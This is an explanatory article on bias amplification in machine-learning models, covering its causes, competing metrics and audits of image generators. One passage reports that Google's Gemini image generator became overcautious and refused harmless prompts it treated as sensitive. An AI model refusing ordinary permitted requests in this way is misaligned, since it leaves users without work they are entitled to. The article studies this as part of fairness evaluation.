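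How the model changes during training explains why it matters whether the group or the class is easier to recognise. With the 20% and 80% split, a model can get 80% of its answers right by labelling every inverted image negative and every other image positive. Inversion is easy to detect, so this is the fastest way to reduce errors at the start. But the model labels 0% of the inverted images positive, when the true figure is 20%, and 100% of the others, when it is 80%. The gap between the two groups therefore grows from 60 points in the data to 100 points in the predictions. To do better, the model has to learn what the objects look like, which takes longer.

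The networks followed this pattern. They quickly became accurate on images whose inversion matched their class, but at first did very badly on the rest. As they learned to recognise the objects, they improved on the mismatched images and amplification fell.

Hall and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. In one test, they swapped the class and the group, so the model had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the object in the image defined the group. The class was now easier to recognise than the group, and the model reduced the bias early in training. In the other test, they laid a picture showing the class and a picture showing the group over each other. The model reduced the bias when the class picture was more visible, and amplification began to rise once the group picture became more visible.

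Something similar could have happened with imSitu, though there the classifier would have used the activity, which is easier to recognize, as a cue for the person's sex. A kitchen is often obvious even when the cook has their back to the camera.

The experiment used only images, with two classes and two groups, and the researchers chose a group signal that was very easy to detect. They suggest that developers choose a model's size and training time partly to minimise amplification. To do this, developers need to know which group each person belongs to, but they often don't have that information or prefer not to collect it.

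### Weak clues, small minorities and shared models

Models can also amplify bias by relying too heavily on features that are only slightly informative. Leino and colleagues found that this happens when training data are scarce and the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting mistakes roughly cancel out if the weak features point equally often to each answer, but if most of them point to the same answer, the mistakes add up and the model predicts that answer too often, even when both answers are equally common in the data.

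The mathematical part of the paper assumes that the features follow bell curves and are independent within each class. The researchers also tested a remedy on real data, which was to remove all but the most influential features. A network that labelled celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not had overpredicted one label by 7.7 percentage points. Removing weak features cut this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate cancer dataset, the excess fell from 47.3 points to 10.0, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. Results on other datasets barely changed. These figures measure how much a model overpredicts a label across all the people in the data, so they don't show whether it treated men and women differently.

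Small groups pose another problem for gradient descent. Each step follows the direction that most reduces the total error, and a group that makes up 3% of the data usually has little influence on that direction. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyzed the consequences mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They compare a model that fits all of the data with a "stereotypical" model that fits only the majority. They assume that the error changes smoothly as the weights change, that the minority contributes very little to the error's slope and curvature, and that the error's low points are distinct instead of lying along flat valleys.

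Under these assumptions, every solution for the full data has a stereotypical solution nearby. A step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, except in small regions around the stereotypical solutions, where the steps favour the minority. The slope there is very shallow, so progress is slow and a developer could easily think that training had finished.

One of their examples is a model with a single weight. The majority's error is lowest when the weight is 0 and the minority's when it is 1, but the minority has only a hundredth of the influence, so the total error is lowest at about 0.01. If the weight starts at −2 and each step is 1% of the slope, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and roughly 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.01. Only those last steps take account of how the minority differs.

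For a run that passes through a stereotypical solution, they prove a minimum for this extra time:

extra training time ≥ (1/Λ) × log(1/ε)

Λ is the greatest curvature of the total error, and ε is the share of the remaining distance that the developer is willing to leave. Most runs start from a luckier point. In a test on images, about 3% of which belonged to the minority, a network reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on the minority took 140 passes to reach 99% from a random start, and 600 from an unlucky one.

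In census data where high-income women were 3% of the training set, the model reached 90% accuracy overall, then needed more than four times as much additional training to get 90% of those women right. Larger image networks needed less extra training than small ones, but still needed some. Most of these results measure accuracy on the training examples, so they are better evidence of how long a model takes to fit the minority than of how well it handles new cases.

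Longer training won't always help. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare a single model trained on two groups with a pair of models, each trained on one group. They say bias amplification occurs when the gap in test error between the groups is larger for the joint model than for the separate models. For example, if the separate models' errors were 10 and 14 and the joint model's were 8 and 16, the gap would double from 4 to 8.

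They analyse ridge regression, a type of linear regression that penalises large weights, and a version that imitates a simple neural network. Their theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and very large numbers of examples, features and parameters that grow in proportion to one another. It predicts that a joint model can amplify bias even if the groups are the same size. In their simulations, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified bias more as training went on, whereas smaller models tended to reduce it. There may therefore be a best time to stop training.

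A shared model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained one network on red and green handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. The gap in error between the two colours was smaller than with a separate model for each, because what the shared model learned from the cleaner red digits also applied to the green ones.

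The advice about training time conflicts less than it seems, because Bachoc and colleagues measure how long a model takes to learn about a minority in its training data, while Subramonian and colleagues measure errors on new data. A large model could keep improving on the minority examples it has seen while the gap on unseen examples widens.

### Is amplification the price of accuracy?

Reducing amplification sometimes makes a model less accurate, because argmax gives the answer most likely to be right. Dong and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are the best that anyone could derive from the available information, no other rule is more accurate on average than argmax. Leino and colleagues show that some amplification cannot be removed without losing accuracy. If 75% of cases belong to one class and the features barely separate the classes, the most accurate model predicts the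 common class almost every time. Hall and colleagues found a modest trade-off, because the setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that maximised accuracy.

But the loss of accuracy can be very small, because it depends on the probability the model gave to each answer that changes. In the example with 300 photographs, the model could restore the 67% share of women by relabelling 50 of the unclear cooks as men. Each of those cooks had a two-in-three chance of being a woman, so the model would lose about 17 correct answers, and its accuracy would fall from 83% to 78%. If the chance had been only 51%, the model would have lost about one correct answer.

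A correction can therefore limit the loss of accuracy by changing the closest calls first. Dong and colleagues did this with the voter database by fixing the number of people in each racial group at the total implied by the model's probabilities, then assigning the labels as accurately as possible. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 84.1%. The bias caused by argmax disappeared, but the bias from inaccurate probabilities remained. Sampling also removed the argmax bias, but it reduced accuracy to 77.6%. The correction for imSitu also reduced accuracy only slightly, though it removed less than half of the amplification.

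When amplification comes from poor training, reducing it may not lower accuracy. Leino and colleagues found that removing weak features often made their models both more accurate and less biased. Hall and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more data had the same effect. More recently, *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reported leading accuracy on image benchmarks and a large reduction in amplification.

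The objection also depends on overall accuracy being the only kind that matters. With argmax, the model in the example labels about 83% of the cooks correctly, including all of the women but only half of the men. A developer who cared equally about accuracy for each sex would average 100% and 50% to get 75%. Relabelling 50 of the unclear cooks as men would change accuracy to about 83% for women and 67% for men, but the average would still be 75%.

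Some uses don't require a label for each person. A researcher who only wants to know how many cooks are women can add up the model's probabilities. For the 150 unclear photographs, that gives 100 women and 50 men, which is correct. Dong and colleagues recommend using probabilities this way where possible, and choosing labels only when someone has to make a decision about an individual.

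## How amplification is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers have proposed several formulas for bias amplification, and the same predictions can show a rise in bias under one and a fall under another. Zhao and colleagues measured amplification in imSitu by comparing each sex's share of an activity in the data and in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky instead compared how often each sex did the activity. Others trained a second model to guess a person's sex from the labels, or looked at combinations of labels. The results disagree mostly because the formulas treat different data as unbiased.

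### Two ways to count

The 2017 metric of Zhao and colleagues is an average over tasks, which are the activities or objects that the model has to recognise:

score = (1 / |T|) × Σ y(a,t) × Δ(a,t)

Δ(a,t) = P(predicted a | predicted t) − P(a | t)

Here a is a group, t is a task, |T| is the number of tasks, and Σ adds up the results for every pair of group and task. P(a | t) is the group's share of the training images that show the task. P(predicted a | predicted t) is the share of the images the model labels with that task in which it also labels the person as a member of the group. The term y(a,t) is 1 if P(a | t) is greater than 1 divided by the number of groups, and 0 otherwise. With two groups, a pair counts only if the group makes up more than half of the training images that show the task.

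Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric also averages over the number of groups, |A|:

score = (1 / (|A| × |T|)) × Σ [y(a,t) × Δ(a,t) − (1 − y(a,t)) × Δ(a,t)]

The switch is now 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t). Otherwise it is 0, and the formula reverses the sign of Δ. A pairing that was rare in the data and becomes rarer in the predictions then counts as amplification too. The change Δ has two versions:

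from group to task: Δ(a,t) = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a)

from task to group: Δ(a,t) = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t)

Each version uses one prediction and one true label. The group-to-task score shows whether a person's sex affects which activity the model predicts, and the task-to-group score shows whether the activity affects which sex the model predicts.

### An example where the signs differ

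Suppose a dataset has 100 women and 300 men, and a model labels everyone's sex correctly but makes mistakes about who is cooking.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the photographs | 100 | 300 |
| Cooking in the data | 60 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
| Cooking according to the model | 75 (75%) | 60 (20%) |
| Share of the cooks in the data | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the cooks according to the model | 56% | 44% |

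The 2017 metric counts only men here, because they are 60% of the cooks and the threshold is one half. The model lowers their share to 44%, so the score is 0.44 − 0.60, or about −0.16. By this measure, the model has reduced the bias.

Women are a quarter of the people in the data, and 37.5% of everyone cooks. If sex and cooking were unrelated, about 9% of the people would be women who cook. The true figure is 15%, so the directional metric counts cooking as associated with women. The model's predictions raise women's rate of cooking by 0.15 and lower men's by 0.10, and both changes strengthen that association. The group-to-task score is the average size of these two changes, +0.125. The simple subtraction in *BRIDGE the Gap* gives +0.25, twice as much, because it measures how much the gap between the sexes grew, from 30 percentage points to 55.

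The signs differ because the groups are different sizes. Men are most of the cooks only because they are most of the people, and the threshold of one half does not adjust for group size. If the dataset had 100 men with the same rates of cooking, women would be 67% of the cooks in the data and 79% in the predictions, and the 2017 metric would also show a rise, of about 0.12.

Wang and Russakovsky found the same problem in MS-COCO, where 71% of the people are men. Men appeared in only 56% of the images with ovens, but the 2017 metric still treated ovens as a male object because that share was above half. The model linked ovens with women more strongly than the data did, but the metric gave a score of −0.10.

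Counting only positive links can also miss amplification, especially with more than two groups. In another of their examples, 40 of 50 people in one group do a task, 10 of 50 in a second group and 20 of 30 in a third. A model gets the first group right, but predicts that nobody in the second group and everybody in the third does the task. The 2017 metric gives zero because only the first group passes its threshold, and that group's share of the people doing the task hasn't changed. The directional score is 0.18.

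### Finding which prediction is at fault

Separating the two directions can show a developer what to fix. In the MS-COCO data, men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards, and in 83% of the images where the model predicted a keyboard. The error lay mainly in the prediction of sex. When a keyboard was present, the model labelled the person a man 78% of the time, although the true figure was 70%. It predicted keyboards in 0.20% of men's images, but they occurred in 0.32%. Retraining the part that recognises objects would therefore not have corrected the main error.

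Wang and Russakovsky tested the distinction by covering up the people in the images. As they covered more of each person, the model had fewer clues to the person's sex and had to rely on surrounding objects. The task-to-group score rose from 0.027 to 0.049, and the group-to-task score fell from 0.001 to −0.005. The 2017 metric, which mixes the two directions, rose from 0.010 to 0.019.

Task-to-group amplification can arise only if a model predicts people's sex, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need to do this. A captioning system could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman". They found that Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get gendered words right, reduced task-to-group amplification but increased group-to-task amplification for some objects. Even if a model doesn't predict sex, auditors need to know people's sex to measure group-to-task amplification, ideally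 from self-reports.

### Guessing a person's sex from the labels

Both counting metrics can fail when the data are balanced. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are cooking, and a model labels 70 of the women and 30 of the men as cooks. The gap between women and men has grown from zero to 40 points, but both metrics give zero. The 2017 metric counts nothing because neither sex makes up more than half of the cooks in the data. The directional metric has no link between sex and cooking in the data to compare with, so the 20-point rise for women and the 20-point fall for men cancel out.

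A model can learn this kind of bias from things nobody labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give the example of children, who often appear in cooking scenes. If children also appear more often with women than with men across the collection, a model that treats a child as a sign of cooking will label too many women as cooks, even if the cooking images are split equally between women and men.

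To detect this, they measured leakage, which is how well another model, called an attacker, can guess a person's sex from a list of labels. One attacker learns from the true labels and another from the predictions:

amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

Model leakage is the share of people whose sex the attacker guesses correctly from the model's predictions. Dataset leakage is the same share when the attacker guesses from the true labels, with enough random errors added to make them only as accurate as the model. Random errors make labels less informative about sex, so a comparison with perfect labels would understate the leakage the model added.

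They trained models to recognise objects or activities, not sex, using the original images and then a smaller set in which each label appeared equally or almost equally often with men and women. An attacker guessing sex with no information would be right half the time.

| Training images | Correct guesses from true labels | From true labels with random errors | From the model's predictions | Amplification |
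|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| MS-COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the information about sex from the labels but did not reduce amplification. Even when the researchers blacked out the people completely, amplification was still 5.3 points on MS-COCO and 10.1 on imSitu. The size of these figures is less certain than their direction, because the attackers received the models' raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Raw scores carry more detail, which may account for part of the measured amplification.

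Leakage also gave a different result for Zhao and colleagues' correction. By the 2017 metric, the correction removed nearly half of the amplification on MS-COCO, but by leakage, amplification rose from 12.9 points to 13.2. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 4.8 points by training the model against a second model, which was trained to detect sex from the first model's internal features. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses leakage, matching accuracy in the same way and averaging the results of five runs.

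### Adding direction to leakage

Leakage has no direction, so it cannot separate a faulty prediction of the activity from a faulty prediction of sex. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combine the two ideas in a measure called directional predictability amplification:

DPA = (Ψ_model − Ψ_data) / (Ψ_model + Ψ_data)

In the group-to-task direction, Ψ_data measures how well an attacker can predict the true activity from a person's sex, and Ψ_model measures how well an attacker can predict the model's answer from the person's sex. In the task-to-group direction, the attackers use the true activity to predict either the person's true sex or the sex that the model assigned. Any score of prediction quality works if zero means no predictability. As with leakage, the researchers first add random errors to the true labels so that the labels are only as accurate as the model.

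DPA measures relative change and always lies between −1 and 1. If predictability rises from 0 to 0.05, DPA is 1, but if it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, DPA is about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues defend this by arguing that adding bias to clean data is worse than adding the same amount to already biased data. That is a value judgement, and it means a small absolute change can produce a high DPA score.

The experiment of covering people up was repeated with a newer type of image model. The model's estimated reliance on the background when predicting sex rose with each stage of covering. On unbalanced MS-COCO images, DPA rose from −0.02 to 0.81 and the directional metric from −0.02 to 0.06, while leakage amplification first rose and then fell. On balanced images, DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10 and the directional metric stayed at zero. The model had begun to use skis and ski poles, which were not among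 the labelled objects.

In another test, the researchers added a bias themselves. They took equal numbers of images of men and women, with and without sinks, and changed a single pixel more often in images of men with sinks and of women without them. The model learned to use the pixel. It was right about whether there was a sink 71% to 75% of the time when the altered pixel was present, compared with about 55% when it wasn't. DPA rose from 0.08 to 0.14 as the researchers strengthened the pattern, while the directional metric again stayed at zero.

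They then ranked nine image models trained on imSitu by how strongly each model's internal representation of sex affected its activity predictions. DPA produced the same ranking on balanced data and swapped one neighbouring pair on unbalanced data. No other metric came as close. The ranking used as the standard is itself an estimate, so this agreement doesn't show that either method is correct.

Leakage amplification on the balanced images was close to zero in these experiments, although Wang and colleagues had measured 10 to 22 points on balanced versions of the same two collections. The two teams used different models and subsets of the images, so published leakage figures are hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

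DPA and the directional metric can also differ in sign. Tokas and colleagues trained a decision tree on COMPAS records to predict both whether a person would be arrested again within two years and whether the person was black or white. In the task-to-group direction, the directional score was −0.08 and DPA was +0.06. The directional score was negative because the model's predictions of race were less closely tied to rearrest than true race was. But the model was wrong about race 31% of the time, and random errors at that rate would have weakened the link even more. DPA accounts for those errors, so it was positive.

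Tokas and colleagues suggest using DPA where equal numbers in every combination would be a sensible ideal, such as photographs of men and women indoors and outdoors, but using the directional metric for hiring. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and a company hires 50 men and 25 women, the hiring rate is 25% for both. The directional metric treats these data as unbiased, but DPA treats them as biased because most people are rejected and the numbers in the four combinations of sex and outcome are unequal.

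Measuring bias as a ratio can give a different result. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a logistic regression model on COMPAS data and divided one group's rate by the other's. By that measure, the model was more biased than its data, whereas the directional metric had shown bias falling in both directions for the decision tree. The models differ, so these results don't strictly conflict, but a ratio and a difference can disagree even about the same predictions. If two groups' selection rates go from 60% and 50% in the data to 28% and 20% in the predictions, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, while the ratio worsens from 0.83 to 0.71.

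### When single labels look fine and combinations don't

In imSitu, most people unloading something are men, and so are most people indoors. But most people unloading something indoors are women, often with laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) point out in *Men Also Do Laundry* that a model can learn from such combinations, and that metrics computed on one label at a time will miss them.

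In one experiment, researchers divided pictures of handwritten digits into two arbitrary groups and turned some corner pixels white. Each white corner, taken alone, was equally common in both groups. But when the top-left and bottom-left corners were both white, the image belonged to one particular group 80% of the time, and the trained models predicted that group for 92% of those images. When all three marked corners were white, the share was 94% in the data and 100% in the predictions. Single-label metrics, which consider each corner separately, measured the amplification as 0.0.

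Their multi-attribute metric covers every combination of labels that occurs in both the training and test images. It averages the size of the changes, ignoring their direction, and also reports how much the changes vary. For these digits, the version based on the 2017 metric gave 9.2 on a scale where a full shift in a group's share is 100.

Ignoring the sign of each change stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. On a version of imSitu with each label balanced by sex, the ordinary task-to-group score was 0.7, but the average size of the changes was 11.9. A net score can hide large changes, as can an audit that pools results from different jobs.

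The choice of metric also affects which remedies seem to work. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang tested a method that drops some training images to weaken unwanted links. On MS-COCO, it moved the 2017 metric from −0.6 to 0.3, slightly closer to zero, but raised the multi-attribute version from 14.5 to 17.2. No method they tested did best on every metric for both image collections.

A model that reduces bias can get the same multi-attribute score as one that increases it, and Tokas and colleagues criticise the metric for this. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang acknowledge the problem and advise reporting the signed figures as well. They add that a negative score isn't always good. In imSitu, 52% of the people typing are women, so a model that predicts too few women typing is scored as less biased even though it makes those women less visible.

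The metric is unreliable for rare combinations, because a share based on a handful of images can change sharply by chance. It is also misleading if the test images have a different mix from the training images, because a model that classifies the test images correctly will then depart from the training data. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* shows this with coloured digits whose colours were strongly linked to particular numbers in training. A corrective method raised accuracy on the test images from 25.5% to 74.6%, but the multi-attribute score got worse, rising from 14.5 to 26.7.

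The paper instead proposes comparing predictions with the test images' true labels. By that measure, the corrective method reduced amplification from 1.07 to 0.32. The new measure still gives extra weight to rarer combinations, so it needs enough test images to keep chance errors small.

### One training run is not enough

Two models can have the same design, data and accuracy and still differ in fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a small neural network to predict income from American census data. They compared true-positive and false-positive rates for men and women, and found the gap between the sexes varied much more from run to run than overall performance did.

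Training randomizes at least two things, the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. The researchers trained 50 networks varying only the starting weights and another 50 varying only the order. Almost all of the variation in fairness came from the order. The most recent examples strongly influenced the model, and its predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable, so the fairness gap between groups could change considerably from one pass through the data to the next.

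Amplification scores also vary between training runs, because the model's predictions change while the baseline stays fixed. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image model five times each to judge whether people in celebrity photographs were young or had big noses. The models ranked consistently on accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so the researchers could not say which type was fairer. They could show that the balance of groups in the training data affected amplification, because changing the balance shifted the scores by more than they varied between runs. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading conferences and found that 25 gave fairness results without error bars.

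Training a very large model repeatedly is expensive, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the variation between passes within a single run instead, once accuracy has settled. They also show that a developer can make the gap smaller or larger by choosing the order of the examples in the final pass, with little effect on accuracy. A developer who reports only one run could therefore have picked a lucky or carefully arranged one.

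Even with a fixed model, a small test sample adds uncertainty. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that researchers commonly test image generators by generating many pictures of one category and having a person or another model count how many fit the stereotype. If 70 of 100 pictures do, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, not including counting mistakes.

An amplification score should also be reported with the model's accuracy. In the example with 100 women and 300 men, a model that ignored the photographs and labelled a random 37.5% of each group as cooks would get a directional score of −0.15. It would seem to have reduced the bias but would be right only about 53% of the time. The counting metrics don't depend on which individuals a model gets right, either. A model that labelled exactly 60 women and 90 men as cooks would score zero even if many of those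 people weren't cooks.

### Whether the baseline was just

No amplification metric can show that the baseline was fair. Wang and Russakovsky calculated the directional score for COMPAS's risk predictions at different cut-offs and found it close to zero at almost all of them. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the tool labelled high-risk differed greatly between black and white people at every realistic cut-off. The training labels came from arrest records, which can reflect unequal policing as well as unequal behaviour.

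Some tasks have no true answer to serve as a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky studied FitBERT, a tool that uses the language model BERT to fill in blanks in sentences, and measured how strongly an occupation affected its choice between "he" and "she". The amplification score was 0.14 against a baseline of equal use of the two pronouns, 0.04 against the frequencies in English Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data, and −0.13 against American employment statistics for 2016. FitBERT's outputs were the same each time, so the choice of baseline alone determined whether the tool appeared to amplify bias or reduce it.

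## Image generators that stereotyped, and a correction that overshot

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. If someone asks for "a photo of an engineer", the generator has to give the engineer a sex and skin colour, and no single combination is wrong, so bias becomes visible only across many pictures. Early audits of Stable Diffusion, a free and widely used generator, found that its pictures of workers were far more stereotyped than the American workforce. Later work traced much of the apparent gap between the generator and its training data to how researchers had compared the two. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, produced pictures of black Nazi soldiers.

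### Two audits of Stable Diffusion

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. They classified the images with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so that similar things get similar numbers. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of people in each group, using people who had stated their own sex and race. They then assigned each generated face to the sex and the race (white, black or Asian) with the closest average.

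By this coding, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of those in the United States. All of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. Besides exaggerating real differences, the generator reversed one. American cooks are more likely to be white than American chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white.

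CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so this coding shows how the model represents a face, which may differ from what a person would see. For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), journalists judged sex by eye instead. They generated 5,100 images, 300 for each of seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs and three words related to crime. For skin colour, they averaged the colour of each face, matched it to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted the three darkest types as darker skin.

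Only about 3% of the generated judges were women, compared with 34% of American judges. The model gave darker skin to 70% of fast-food workers, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. It also gave darker skin to more than 80% of prison inmates, although people of colour make up less than half of the federal prison population. Its images of chief executives and lawyers were fairly close to the actual workforce, which is more than 80% white in both occupations. The figures for sex are more reliable than those for skin colour, because skin colour is not the same as race and lighting can change how dark a face looks.

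Prompts that contradicted a stereotype did not always override it. When Bianchi and colleagues requested "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. Pictures without people were also biased. When a prompt asked for a front door without giving a location, 99% of the images most closely matched a North American door.

### How captions exaggerated the amplification

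Both audits compared the generator with American employment figures, so they could not show how much of the bias came from its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared it with the data directly. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a huge collection of web images with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job, and generated 500 images with each of four prompts that didn't mention sex. CLIP judged the sex of the people, and the researchers kept only images with a single face and a confident judgement. They then calculated:

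amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. Those figures are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, excluding occupations that were mostly one sex in the training images and mostly the other in the generated ones.

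But about 60% of the captions stated the person's sex, while none of the prompts did. Caption writers are also more likely to mention sex when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of women and 800 of men, and the captions mention sex for 136 of the women and 240 of the men. The other captions belong to pictures of 64 women and 560 men, so women's share falls from 20% in the full set to about 10% in this group. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in this group because it doesn't mention sex. A generator that reproduced the group perfectly would draw about 10% women, and a researcher who compared that with all 1,000 pictures would wrongly conclude that the generator had amplified the bias by about 10 points.

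Images of engineers followed this pattern. Women were 40% of the engineers in images whose captions mentioned sex, but only 10% in images whose captions didn't. They were also exactly 10% of the engineers in the generated images.

Captions and prompts can also use the same word for different things. In LAION, "president" often means the head of a company or a club, but Stable Diffusion usually generated a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. In a final test, they eliminated the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten images for each.

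| What the researchers compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Prompts with captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 points |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Prompts with the most similar captions that don't mention sex | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex, used as prompts | 2.05 points |

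The 0.68 figure makes the generator look better than it should, because a caption that mentions a "female mechanic" already specifies the person's sex. When captions mentioned sex, the generated person's sex matched that of the person in the training image 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better test, but the captions behind it can still contain clues such as clothing, and few users write prompts like them.

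Some amplification remained unexplained. With the closest captions that didn't mention sex, it fell to 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", statistically indistinguishable from zero, but was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Some of the remainder may come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. CLIP's training data are not public, so the researchers could not measure its contribution.

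The earlier audits are still correct, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets nine men for every woman. But this explanation changes what a developer might do about the imbalance. If the generator is faithfully copying pictures whose captions leave out sex, changing the captions could help. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to look more like the prompts people type.

### Gemini's correction

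Developers have often tried to correct the output instead. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts after DALL-E 2 drew chief executives mostly as white men. Developers can control the mix of people this way because generators usually draw the sex that a prompt specifies. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E did show a range of people in different occupations, but when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to someone else.

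In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon objected to pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and to apparent refusals to show white people. Google paused the feature within three weeks of its launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained how Gemini should handle requests for images of people. Because Gemini has users all over the world, a general request, such as one for football players, should produce a range of people. A request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

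Raghavan said Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it showed but had not accounted for requests where variety would obviously be wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He did not explain in the post how the tuning worked.

This was a bias-intent mismatch, which Google acknowledged. Its size is unknown because Google did not publish how often either fault occurred. Counting only the variety of people in the pictures would not have revealed the first fault, and might even have made the Viking pictures look like a success. To catch it, Google would have needed to test general and specific requests separately and judge the pictures from specific requests by their accuracy.

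Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public (2024), he promised structural changes, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

### Audits of newer generators

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found both stereotyping and overcorrection, sometimes in the same family of models. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared images from five generators with the American workforce in 365 occupations and found that, on average, the images overrepresented men.

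Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not steadily improved in how they represent women. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images with four successive versions, covering 20 occupations and five phrasings of the prompt. Face-analysis software labeled the sex of each person, and its labels matched one researcher's on 48 of 50 images. Compared with American workforce data, the versions underrepresented women by an average of 27, 28, 31 and 20 percentage points, from oldest to newest. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated ones.

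The generators also showed too many men in jobs that women dominate. Women are 92% of American hair stylists but were 31% of those drawn by the third version, SDXL. This is a bias towards men, but it runs against the stereotype of the job. The formula that Seshadri and colleagues used would give a score of 19 − 42 = −23, as if the generator had reduced the bias. They avoided this by excluding jobs in which the majority gender switched.

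For race, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Each of their 150 prompts mentioned an occupation, a place or a surname, and they generated 100 images per prompt with each model. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the race of each person, and the researchers compared the results with US census data using total variation distance:

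TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is a racial group's share of the images, Q(x) is its share in the census data, and Σ adds up the differences across groups. The result is the share of images that would have to show someone of a different race for the set to match the census. That share averaged 0.31 for Flux and Imagen, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion.

All three models showed too few black people. Imagen fell short of the census figure for every prompt where black people made up more than 5% of the real group. Flux and Imagen showed too many white people, but Stable Diffusion showed too few and often drew Asian people instead, including as chief executives and actors. The comparison is with the United States, and Asian people make up a much larger share of the world's population, so this is not necessarily overcorrection. The classifier was unreliable for Hispanic people, and the two human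 reviewers often disagreed about them.

Even a prompt that mentions no job can produce a very narrow range of people. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images using four phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Women made up 94% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, while men made up 71% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Pooling the two models' results would have given 62% women and hidden how far each model skewed. About 96% of the people from each model were white, and the classification software labeled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as black or Asian.

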